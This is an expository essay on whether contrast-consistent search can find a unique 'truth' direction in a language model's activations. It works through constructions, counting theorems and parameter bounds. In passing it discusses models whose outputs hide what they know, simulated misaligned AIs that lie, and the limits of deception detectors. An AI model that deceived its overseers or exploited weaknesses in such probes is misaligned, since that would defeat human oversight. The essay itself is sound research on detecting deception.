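# Can a neural network have exponentially many truth-like features?

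## The search for truth inside a model, and why the number of candidates matters

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers in AI safety study truth probes because a model's output may not reflect the information the model holds. Developers train language models to continue human text, including its misconceptions, and often then train them to win the approval of human raters, who miss errors they cannot check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that making models larger would probably not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective. They proposed searching for truth in the internal state instead of the output, without labels showing which statements are true.

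A search without labels needs another way to identify truth. Burns and colleagues used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A feature that represents truth passes this test, but so may others, such as one that represents what most people believe. How far we can trust the method depends partly on how many other features pass. In the discussion that followed the paper, estimates ranged from a handful to numbers with dozens of digits.

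### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text in a series of layers. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that an input produces at a given layer is called its activation, and the length of the list is the network's hidden width, d. GPT-J, one of the six models in the 2022 experiments, has a hidden width of 4,096.

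An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is also a list of d numbers. The activation's score along that direction is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A linear probe adds a constant to the score and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, it turns −2 into 0.12, 0 into 0.5, and 2 into 0.88.

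Suppose a network has a hidden width of only 3, and a researcher gives it two questions from the paper, each answered once "Yes" and once "No". Suppose also that the first coordinate tracks the wording of the answer, the second tracks truth, and the third tracks the subject, with +1 for animals and −1 for arithmetic.

| Question and answer | Activation | Activation minus the mean of its group |
|---|---|---|
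| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−3, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (3, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−3, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |

The direction (0, 1, 0) gives the first row a score of 0×3 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. A probe along this direction, with its constant at zero, assigns a probability of 0.88 to both true rows and 0.12 to both false ones. In a real model such as GPT-J, a direction that tracks truth, if there is one, would probably have thousands of non-zero entries, and nobody would recognise it by inspection. Logistic regression, a standard technique, can fit the weights using labels, but fitting them without labels is difficult.

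### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts by turning each yes-no question into a contrast pair, which consists of the question with the answer "Yes" and the same question with the answer "No". One member of each pair is true and the other is false, though the researcher need not know which. The researcher runs both through the network and records the two activations. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

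The two activations in a pair differ in two obvious ways. One comes from a true statement and the other from a false one, and one comes from text ending in "Yes" and the other from text ending in "No". Only the first difference is of interest. To remove the second, CCS normalises the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. In the example, the averages are (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), and subtracting them gives the last column of the table.

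The example also shows why the subtraction matters. Without it, a probe along (1, 0, 0) gives every "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and every "No" a probability of 0.05. These probabilities are confident and each pair sums to one, but the probe is just answering "Yes" to every question. After the subtraction, it outputs 0.5 throughout. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference will be knowledge once this one is removed, but it may be something else.

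CCS then fits a single linear probe to the normalised activations. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe assigns to the "Yes" statement of a pair and p⁻ for the probability that it assigns to the "No" statement. An optimiser adjusts the probe's d weights and its constant to make the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. If this were the only term, a probe could minimise it by outputting 0.5 for everything, without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. It is also insufficient alone, because a probe that outputs 0 for every statement satisfies it perfectly while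 calling both answers to every question false.

Both terms are zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. A sigmoid approaches those values but never reaches them, so in practice the goal is a low loss. A probe that ignores its input and outputs the same p for every statement has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. A probe with a loss above 0.2 does worse than the best constant guess.

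In the three-number example, the truth direction (0, 1, 0) has a loss of about 0.014, and doubling its weights lowers the loss to about 0.0003. The subject direction (0, 0, 1) has a loss of about 0.52 because it gives both answers to the same question the same probability. The loss therefore rules out some directions, but it is low for any direction that puts the two halves of each pair clearly on opposite sides. Here, a "truth-like direction" means a direction whose probe has low CCS loss, whether or not it tracks truth.

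To answer a question, the trained probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Values above 0.5 count as one answer and values below it as the other, but it remains open which answer is "true" and which is "false". A probe's labelling is its assignment of true or false to every question in a dataset. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by −1 turns every probability p into 1 − p, which reverses the labelling. If each pair of probabilities sums to one, the reversal swaps p⁺ with p⁻, and neither term of the loss changes. In the example, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) have exactly the same loss, although the second probe labels it false that cats are mammals and true that 22 + 59 is 237.

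Burns and colleagues acknowledged this. In their evaluation, they tried both readings of each probe and kept the one with the higher accuracy on the test set, so no CCS probe could score below 50 percent. They also suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct reading without labels, presumably because joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement.

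With that allowance, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets, which was better than many people had expected. The datasets covered tasks such as sentiment classification and common-sense reasoning. The models' own preferred answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2 percent, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7 percent. (These averages exclude one of the six models, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.) Results varied a good deal by model, and on RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than the model's own answers. EleutherAI, a research group that built on CCS, found that the method's effectiveness could also vary widely between runs.

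Probes that Burns and colleagues trained on one dataset often did about as well on other datasets, including ones with quite different answer labels, which suggests that CCS was finding something common to the tasks. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts. On UnifiedQA, the model most affected, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is some evidence that the probe was doing more than predicting the answer the model was about to give. It is weaker evidence about lying, because they noticed that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, and the model's accuracy may have fallen simply because the text was unfamiliar.

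Neither finding shows that the common element is truth. On ordinary questions, "this is true" and "an informed person would say this is true" give nearly the same labels, and a probe for either one would transfer between datasets. Interest in label-free methods has outlasted CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, trained a chat assistant without human supervision that outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision.

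### Burns's plan for a few remaining bits

Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, explained his larger purpose in an accompanying post in December 2022. He imagined a future language model, "GPT-n", that knows far more than any human. People could not label that model's hardest claims as true or false, so supervised probes would have no labels to learn from on those claims. A method that never used human labels might carry over from questions people can check to questions they cannot.

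Burns did not think that CCS as it stood would reveal what such a model "actually believes", because the method was still unreliable and GPT-n might not represent whether a given sentence is true at all. Even if it did, a network trained to predict human text would presumably also represent what a human would say, which passes the negation test just as truth does. He guessed that the language models of the time might represent only what a human would say. To deal with the rival candidates, he proposed a plan based on four hypotheses.

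The first, which the other three depend on, is that GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. Burns argued that few such features would usually be useful to the model. When a model processes an arbitrary question and answer, representing whether the answer is true, and whether a human would think so, may help it predict text. Representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so would rarely help, unless the prompt asked for Gates's opinion. A model may well be able to work out a very large number of such viewpoints, but by this argument, keeping them all in its activations all the time would not help it predict text.

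The second hypothesis is that researchers can find and list all of these features with something like CCS. Burns suggested finding one, then searching for another that has low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and repeating this.

According to the third, one feature on the list will be whether the input is actually true. Burns thought that representing truth would help a model predict what a knowledgeable and honest speaker would write next, much as representing a text's mood helps predict how it continues. In the comments, he gave about a 75 to 80 percent chance that future models would represent truth this way or that developers could easily get them to.

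If these three hypotheses hold, little more information is needed to pick out the truth from the remaining candidates. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and k bits are enough to choose among 2^k. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

The fourth hypothesis is that researchers can supply the remaining bits without labels too. Suppose only two candidates remain, "what a human would say" and "what GPT-n believes". On questions too hard for any human, the first should assign probabilities around 50 percent while the second should still give confident answers, so researchers can tell which is which. Burns also sketched a test for a third candidate, what a misaligned AI system would say. He supposed that such a simulated system would have to keep track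 of when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of an honest system.

A short list of candidates matters at each stage of this plan. A search that finds candidates one at a time will finish only if there are few of them, and the proposed tests contrast particular candidates that someone has already thought of. One commenter who broadly shared Burns's optimism gave a different reason to expect little trouble from rivals. The commenter argued that if researchers can find a very simple representation of truth, such as one that a linear probe can read, it should be far simpler than "answers calculated to look like the truth", which would distinguish the two. Stricter consistency checks should then easily exclude any rival that falls short of such calculated answers.

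Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had tried to build a deception detector out of CCS, also thought the short list of candidates was an important assumption, and they doubted it. They expected advanced models to simulate many other agents and to represent what those agents know in much the same form as their own knowledge. They thought that even a short list might be hard to choose from if every candidate were plausible. They said they had no solid empirical evidence against the assumption. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure of the CCS loss, but not that a linear probe can always express those features.

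### The exchange over the count

The dispute about numbers began in the comments under Burns's post. A commenter called the first hypothesis overly optimistic and wrote that even a few thousand truth-like features would be a hopeful estimate. They thought real models probably have 2 raised to a power in the hundreds. To show that such numbers are possible, they described a set of activations for which every sign pattern is a truth-like direction. A sign pattern is a vector whose d entries are each +1 or −1, so there are 2^d of them. At GPT-J's width, d is 4,096, so singling out one pattern would take 4,096 bits, compared with the ten or so that Burns had allowed for.

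A second commenter replied that the number of features of any kind, including truth-like ones, cannot grow exponentially with the hidden width d. The commenter argued on information-theoretic grounds that a network has at most about as many features as parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and that the parameter count of a well-proportioned transformer grows only about as fast as d² log d.

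In an edit to that reply, the second commenter concluded that the two of them meant different things by "feature". The first seemed to be counting all the distinguishable states of a network. In practice, the second wrote, people use "feature" for something more like effective dimension, the number of independent directions of variation, which grows like the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states.

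The first commenter rejected that description. "Feature" had meant only a direction in activation space, and "truth-like" had meant only that the direction has low CCS loss, which is what CCS looks for. The example contained exponentially many such directions, so theorems about features in some richer sense did not apply to it. The commenter allowed that CCS might improve if it accepted only "actual features" in that richer sense, but did not know what would make a direction qualify.

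## A constructed case with exponentially many truth-like directions

The first commenter's example uses invented activations that you can check by hand. Suppose a network of hidden width d stores exactly d facts, each with its own coordinate. The activation for fact i is e_i, a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and the activation for its negation is −e_i. At d = 3, the second fact has the activation (0, 1, 0) and its negation has (0, −1, 0).

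Take any sign pattern s and write s_i for its i-th entry. The inner product of s with e_i is s_i, since every other term in the sum is zero, and its inner product with −e_i is −s_i. Now take a probe along s with steepness a, meaning that its weights are the entries of s multiplied by a, and set its constant to zero. Its two probabilities for fact i are

p⁺ = σ(a·s_i) and p⁻ = σ(−a·s_i).

For every z, σ(z) and σ(−z) sum to one, so the consistency loss is exactly zero. One of the two scores is a and the other is −a, so the smaller probability is always σ(−a) and the confidence loss is σ(−a)², which is 0.072 at a steepness of 1, 0.014 at 2 and about 0.000045 at 5. The loss does not depend on the pattern s, so all 2^d sign patterns are truth-like directions with exactly the same loss at any given steepness.

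Suppose d = 3 and the questions are whether cats are mammals, whether 22 + 59 is 237, and whether 2 + 2 is 4. Let e_i be the activation for answering "Yes" to question i, so that +1 in a pattern stands for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The correct pattern is (1, −1, 1). The pattern (−1, −1, 1) is correct on the arithmetic but wrong about cats, and (1, 1, 1) stands for "Yes" to all three questions. Each of the eight possible patterns has a loss of 0.000045 at a steepness of 5, so minimising the loss does not favour the correct one.

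### What normalisation removes

The calculation so far leaves out the step in which CCS subtracts each group's mean. In the construction, the mean "Yes" activation is 1/d in every coordinate. Subtracting it changes the "Yes" statement's score from s_i to s_i − s̄, where s̄ is the average of the pattern's entries. The "No" statement's score becomes −(s_i − s̄). The two scores are still exact opposites, so the consistency loss stays at zero.

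The sizes of the scores do change. If k of the d entries are +1 and the rest are −1, then s̄ = (2k − d)/d, so the +1 entries now produce a score of 2(d − k)/d and the −1 entries produce −2k/d. Both scores keep their original sign as long as the pattern contains both +1 and −1 entries. A constant pattern, with k = 0 or k = d, produces a score of zero for every statement.

| Sign pattern | Cats are mammals | 22 + 59 = 237 | 2 + 2 = 4 | "Yes" scores after normalisation | Loss at a = 5 |
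|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 | 0.0008 |
| (1, −1, 1) | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3, −4/3, 2/3 | 0.0008 |
| (1, −1, −1) | Yes | No | No | 4/3, −2/3, −2/3 | 0.0008 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes | −4/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.0008 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | No | Yes | No | −2/3, 4/3, −2/3 | 0.0008 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | No | No | Yes | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 | 0.0008 |
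| (−1, −1, −1) | No | No | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The two constant patterns answer "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything, and the subtraction is meant to remove them. Their loss is 0.25 at any steepness, which is worse than the 0.2 that a probe can reach by ignoring its input. The other 2^d − 2 patterns remain. The count is the same if e_i stands for the true statement of each pair, whichever answer it ends with, because normalisation still removes only the two labellings that give every question the same answer.

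Lopsided patterns, with many more entries of one sign than the other, survive less comfortably. The smallest score that a pattern produces is 2/d times the number of entries in its minority. At GPT-J's width of 4,096, a pattern with a single +1 gives the other 4,095 questions scores of only −1/2,048. A probe along that pattern needs a steepness of 10,240 to give every statement the confidence that a perfectly balanced pattern reaches at 5. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues started each probe from random weights of unit length and trained it for 1,000 epochs, which would probably not be enough to make a probe 2,048 times as steep as a balanced one needs to be. (They also rescaled the activations, but in the construction this multiplies every score by the same positive number.)

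Very few patterns are that lopsided, however. The number of +1 entries in a random pattern of length 4,096 has a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 32, so more than 99.99 percent of patterns have between 1,920 and 2,176. A steepness of 5.4 is enough for all of these. Burns and colleagues also balanced the answers in their datasets, so in a construction matched to their data, the correct pattern would be balanced too, and its steepness would not distinguish it from other balanced patterns.

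### Counting labellings instead of directions

Strictly speaking, the construction has infinitely many truth-like directions. For example, the direction (1, −0.9, 1.1) gives the same three answers as (1, −1, 1) and has nearly the same loss. Any network with even one truth-like direction has infinitely many, because a small enough change to the direction's weights barely changes the loss. So we can't distinguish the construction from a network in which truth is the only candidate by counting directions.

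Labellings are easier to count than directions because a dataset of n questions has at most 2^n labellings. Learning theorists count labellings for the same reason. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) explain in lecture notes for a Georgia Tech course that many different classifiers are effectively identical on a given dataset because they label it identically.

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) considers the space of all possible directions. Each data point defines a plane that separates the directions giving it a positive score from those giving it a negative score. These planes cut the space into cones, and each cone contains all the directions that give one particular labelling of the points. In the three-fact example before normalisation, the cones are the eight octants of three-dimensional space, and one sign pattern points along the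 middle of each. In general, the 2^d sign patterns are one direction from each cone.

This way of counting is generous, because it treats two labellings as different even if they disagree on only one question in a million. But it has the advantage that mathematicians have known the exact number of cones since the nineteenth century.

To use their result for CCS, we need to know which labellings a CCS probe can produce. A probe answers "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because the sigmoid function is increasing and the probe adds the same constant to both scores, this happens exactly when the probe's direction has a positive inner product with the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation. Each question therefore contributes a single point, its difference vector, and the labelling depends only on which side of a plane through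 the origin each point lies on. This holds for every CCS probe, on both real and constructed activations.

### More questions than coordinates

The construction has exactly as many facts as coordinates, so each fact has its own. Real datasets can have far more facts than a network has hidden dimensions, which makes this impossible. A linear probe then cannot produce every labelling, so the total of 2^n no longer applies.

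Thomas Cover gave the number it can produce in a 1965 paper on pattern recognition. His theorem concerns n points in general position in d dimensions, which means that any d of the points are linearly independent. (If n is smaller than d, all n of them must be.) The number of labellings that a plane through the origin can produce is

L(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero when k is larger than m. The formula is older than its use in machine learning. Cover and Efron credit the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli with the general result, and Jakob Steiner with the cases of two and three dimensions, in 1826.

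Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose that n points are in place, and consider one of their L(n, d) labellings when a new point arrives. If some plane that produces this labelling also passes through the new point, then tilting the plane very slightly puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If no such plane exists, the new point can only fall on one side, and the old labelling gives rise to one. The number of labellings that split in two is L(n, d−1), because forcing the plane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom. Hence

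L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1).

A single point has two labellings in any number of dimensions, and applying the rule repeatedly from there produces the formula.

Four points in a plane, for instance, have 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 linear labellings out of 16. The formula also matches the count for the normalised construction. Subtracting the mean makes the d points sum to zero, so they occupy only d − 1 dimensions, and L(d, d−1) = 2^d − 2.

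At a width of 4,096, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Questions (n) | Linear labellings | Share of all 2^n labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2^600 | all |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | all |
| 8,192 | 2^8,191 | half |
| 1,000,000 | at most about 2^38,400 | about 1 in 2^961,600 |

In the first two rows, mean subtraction again removes the two constant labellings. The last row uses a standard bound. When n is much larger than d, L(n, d) is at most roughly (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. With a million questions and 4,096 dimensions, en/d is about 664, or 2^9.4, so the bound is about 2^38,400.

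A million questions therefore rule out nearly all conceivable labellings, but the number of linear labellings that remain has more than 11,500 digits, which makes it much larger than 2^4,096. Adding questions shrinks the share of labellings that are linear but increases their number, because two probes that gave the same answers to all the earlier questions may answer the new one differently. Once n reaches d, there are always at least 2^d linear labellings. The objection that real data hold more facts than dimensions is correct about the share, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the number is exponential in d.

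Two features of real activations could lower this number. The first is that the activations may not be in general position. A network's activations often vary mostly within far fewer than d dimensions, and if the difference vectors lay exactly within r dimensions, r would replace d in the formula. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) sets out the theory for such data, including data that a nonlinear function has first mapped into another space, much as a network maps text to activations. Even a large reduction can leave many labellings. For example, a million questions whose difference vectors spanned only 100 dimensions could have about 2^1,456 linear labellings.

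The other matters more for CCS. Cover's theorem gives the number of labellings that linear probes can produce, but a labelling is truth-like only if some probe produces it with a low loss. In the construction, the two activations of a pair are exact opposites, so any linear labelling has a low loss once the probe is steep enough. In a real network, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" share most of their text, and their activations presumably share much of their content. To put the two activations on opposite sides, a probe has to respond more strongly to their difference than to what they share, and it has to do so for nearly every pair in the dataset. For a large dataset, L(n, d) is therefore only an upper limit on the number of labellings whose probes separate every pair in this way.

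*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) extends Cover's method to objects that each consist of several correlated points, where a classifier has to put all the points of an object on the same side. It derives formulas for the average number of labellings. A contrast pair is such an object if we reverse the sign of its "No" activation and keep the probe's constant at zero, since the two points then have to fall on the same side. The less closely the two points agree, the fewer probes pass. How much this lowers the count for a real language model depends on how its pairs are arranged, which we can't determine from counting theorems.

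The answer is clearer for small datasets. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues took 1,000 questions and used 600 for training. With a single prompt wording, this gives 1,200 activations, far fewer than GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates. If those 1,200 vectors are linearly independent before normalisation, a probe can give them any scores that sum to zero within each group. Each of the 2^600 − 2 non-constant labellings of the training questions then has a probe with a loss as close to zero as we like, even though the pairs are not opposites. The probes for most of these labellings would probably need very large weights. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine wordings at once, which gives 10,800 activations, too many to be linearly independent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

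Their results fit the idea that the loss does little to determine which direction CCS finds. They found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though this varied a lot between datasets. One pair rules out very few directions, so in those cases something other than the loss must have favoured a direction that tracks truth.

### Any yes-no function passes for some probe

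The sign-pattern construction depends on a particular arrangement of activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al.) proves a more general result that holds for any dataset and network because it doesn't restrict the form of the probe.

Their first theorem starts with an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as the correct answer, its opposite, or the result of a coin toss. They then define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" statement of each pair and 1 − h for the "No" statement. The two outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it labels every question as h does.

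The proof works because the CCS loss is an average over pairs, and the term for each pair depends only on the two probabilities within it. We can therefore reverse the answer to any one question without changing the loss. For n questions, this gives 2^n functions with the same loss.

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Its construction takes any probe and any target labelling g, and replaces the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from g. The new probe has the labelling g and the same loss as the old one. So whatever loss CCS achieves in training, for any other set of answers there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

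The second theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used rewards a probability near 0 but not one near 1. If a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Reversing the answer gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, although the probe is no more confident than before. Farquhar and colleagues replaced min(p⁺, p⁻) with the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the loss 0.02 both before and after the reversal. They also used the corrected loss in their experiments.

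Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the statement, including one that looks up the answer in a list. They do not show that training would find such a probe. Requiring the probe to be linear, as CCS does, changes two things.

First, the probe in the first theorem needs the network to have a direction that records whether the proposed answer agrees with h, which reverses when "Yes" becomes "No". A direction that records only h fails the test, as the subject direction did in the earlier example, because it gives both statements in a pair the same score. There are obvious reasons why a model might represent whether an answer agrees with the facts, or with the opinion of someone in the text, but no such reason why it would represent agreement with a function chosen by coin toss. A linear probe may still be able to construct that function from other features if the dataset is small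 enough.

Second, the total is no longer 2^n but Cover's number, which counts only the linear labellings. With fewer questions than dimensions and points in general position, the restriction to linear labellings removes only the two constant ones. With a million questions at GPT-J's width, it removes all but about one in 2^961,600. A large dataset thus gives the linear version of CCS some protection against arbitrary functions, but none against another feature that the network represents along a direction, such as what most people would say. In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found linear probes that had picked up features other than truth.

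The theorems show that low loss alone is no evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS works, it is because the model's activations and the training procedure make the probe more likely to find truth than the alternatives, and that claim needs experimental support. Later methods need such support too, since Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no technique they tested reliably handled all three of the realistic difficulties they set.

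Both theorems concern negation only, and the commenter who broadly shared Burns's optimism expected stricter consistency checks to exclude most rivals. Suppose that 90 of the construction's coordinates store basic facts and another 4,005 store the conjunction of each pair of those facts ("cats are mammals and 2 + 2 is 4"), for 4,095 in all. Suppose also that the method requires a probe to accept a conjunction exactly when it accepts both parts. This reduces the number of acceptable patterns from 2^4,095 to 2^90, which is still about 10^27. Every assignment of true and false to the 90 basic facts extends to a pattern that meets the requirement, because each assignment describes a logically possible world. Such checks can therefore exclude incoherent labellings but cannot identify which coherent labelling matches the actual world.

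### Whether real networks look like this

The first commenter thought that real networks were unlikely to encode facts this way, and the results of CCS itself support that judgement.

If a network had these activations, CCS would return the labelling it happened to start with. The optimiser starts from random weights, which lie in the cone of some random sign pattern. With the constant at zero, the loss on each fact falls as its score moves further from zero on the side where it already lies, so small steps of gradient descent would make the probe steeper without changing its signs. At a width of 4,096, the resulting labelling would nearly always agree with the truth on between 48 and 52 percent of the facts. Repeating the run ten times and keeping the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would not help, because the loss does not favour the correct pattern.

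A probe would also fail to carry over to new questions, because each fact has its own coordinate. Training on some facts would leave the weights for the others close to their random starting values. In the real experiments, CCS probes did much better than chance on new questions and often transferred to other datasets. Unlike a construction with one coordinate per fact, the models in those experiments must have represented something that many questions share, along directions prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find.

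This is good evidence against the particular encoding, but much weaker evidence that there are few truth-like directions. A network could represent one prominent feature that tracks truth fairly well and still have an enormous number of less prominent directions that also pass the test. Directions can also pass approximately, because the loss is an average over questions. If a probe gives both answers a probability of almost 0 on one question in a hundred and is nearly perfect on the rest, its loss is about 0.01. The commenter expected these approximate cases to be much more numerous than the exact ones. The estimate of 2 raised to a power in the hundreds came from a different assumption about real networks, that they represent groups of related facts that a probe can combine in many ways.

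The construction also requires the network to store only d facts. Its 2^d patterns are all sums and differences of the same d coordinate vectors, and the network does not compute them or set aside any parameters for them. They exist only as weights that a researcher could choose for a probe when reading the activations.

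## The argument that parameters limit the number of features

The reply to the sign-pattern example concerned what a network can hold, where the example concerned what a probe can find. Training changes a network only through its parameters. If every feature uses up some of what the parameters can record, a network must eventually run out of room for more. The commenter gave the argument in a few lines, with three premises:

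1. The number of features grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters, "for information theoretic reasons".
2. At a fixed depth, meaning a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters grows as d².
3. The best depth for a network grows as log d.

Together these give at most O(d² log d) features, which means no more than some constant times d² log d once d is large.

The claim about fixed depth only requires counting weights. In a standard transformer layer, the attention part, which moves information between tokens, has four matrices of size d × d. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has one matrix that expands the d numbers to 4d and another that reduces them back to d. This makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer. GPT-3 6.7B, an OpenAI model with the same width as GPT-J, has 32 layers, so its layers have about 12 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.4 billion parameters.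 The construction at that width has 2^4,096 sign patterns, a number with 1,234 digits.

If the argument is right, the number of features is not exponential in d, but it may still be large. Choosing among 6.4 billion candidates takes about 33 bits, compared with the ten or so bits Burns had allowed for.

### How the best depth grows with width

The commenter supported the claim about depth with a link to a paper, probably *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* by Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020). The paper analyses a simplified transformer without activation functions or normalisation, and measures its power by how much the output depends on two halves of the input jointly, not just on each half separately. Up to a depth of about log₃ d, adding layers raises this measure much faster than adding width. Beyond that depth, both raise it about equally.

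In theory, the best depth grows with the logarithm of the width, but log₃ 4,096 is only 7.6, which is too small to be a practical recommendation. To find a working formula, Levine and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and looked for the width at which a deeper network begins to do better than a shallower one of the same size. Their results fit ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555L, where d is the width and L is the number of layers. At a width of 4,096 this gives a best depth of 59 layers, and each doubling of the width adds about 12 more. The networks they trained had at most 600 million parameters, so the figure for 4,096 is an extrapolation.

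More recent work points to power laws instead of a logarithm. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers and concluded that the depth beyond which extra layers do harm grows as d^0.44. In their largest comparison, at about 7 billion parameters, a network with 32 layers of width 4,096 did better than one with 64 layers of width 2,816. However, they trained each network only once. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. They found that one part of the error fell roughly as 1/d and another roughly as 1/L. For a given number of parameters, the sum of these two terms is smallest when depth grows in proportion to width, which makes the number of parameters grow as d³.

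*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) says that developers often keep the ratio of width to depth fixed, but that existing theory can't show this is the best use of computing power. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that the best ratio rises with scale, but that a wide range of ratios does nearly as well with a suitable training method.

| Rule for depth | Growth of parameters | Increase when a width of 4,096 doubles |
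|---|---|---|
| Fixed | d² | 4 times |
| Logarithmic, with the fit of Levine and colleagues | d² log d | 4.8 times |
| d^0.44, from Fahim and Karim | d^2.44 | 5.4 times |
| Proportional to d, from Liu and colleagues | d³ | 8 times |

Doubling the width multiplies the number of sign patterns by 2^4,096. So even if the d² log d in the forum argument is wrong in detail, every rule in the table gives far fewer than exponentially many parameters. The argument depends on its first premise, that features cannot outnumber parameters by more than a constant factor.

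### What it costs to compute any function in a class

The commenter did not derive that premise, and another participant asked for a source. Part of the derivation is easy. A network with P parameters of b bits each takes bP bits to write down, which is how *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates the size of a whole model. The number of bits per parameter has to stay fixed, because a single number of unlimited precision could hold any amount of data in its digits. The limit on bits limits the number of features only if each feature requires some minimum number of bits.

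In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that the number of parameters limits the number of features for certain tasks. They define a parameter-driven algorithm as a fixed procedure T that receives a string of bits and an input. The algorithm computes a class F of different functions on a finite set of inputs if every function f in F has a string P(f) such that T(P(f), u) = f(u) for every input u. In a neural network, T is the architecture and P(f) is the list of trained weights. The definition doesn't restrict how T works, so any bound that follows from it holds for all architectures and activation functions.

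If two different functions f and g had the same string, T would return the same outputs for both, so it would get at least one of them wrong on any input where they differ. Every function therefore needs its own string. There are only 2^k strings of k bits, so if all the strings have the same length, as they do for a network of fixed size and precision, that length is at least log₂|F|, where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

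Allowing strings of different lengths saves very little. If |F| = 2^k, there are fewer than 2^(k−10) strings with fewer than k − 10 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string that short. Adler and Shavit state a bound of log₂|F| bits for almost every function in the class. The bound does not guarantee that any particular function needs that many bits, since a few can have very short strings.

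In the paper's own proof, the strings are messages. Alice wants to send Bob k bits, and they have agreed on a number for each of the 2^k functions. She picks the function whose number is her message and sends its parameters. Bob runs T on every input, works out which function it is, and looks up its number. If most functions had parameters much shorter than k bits, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

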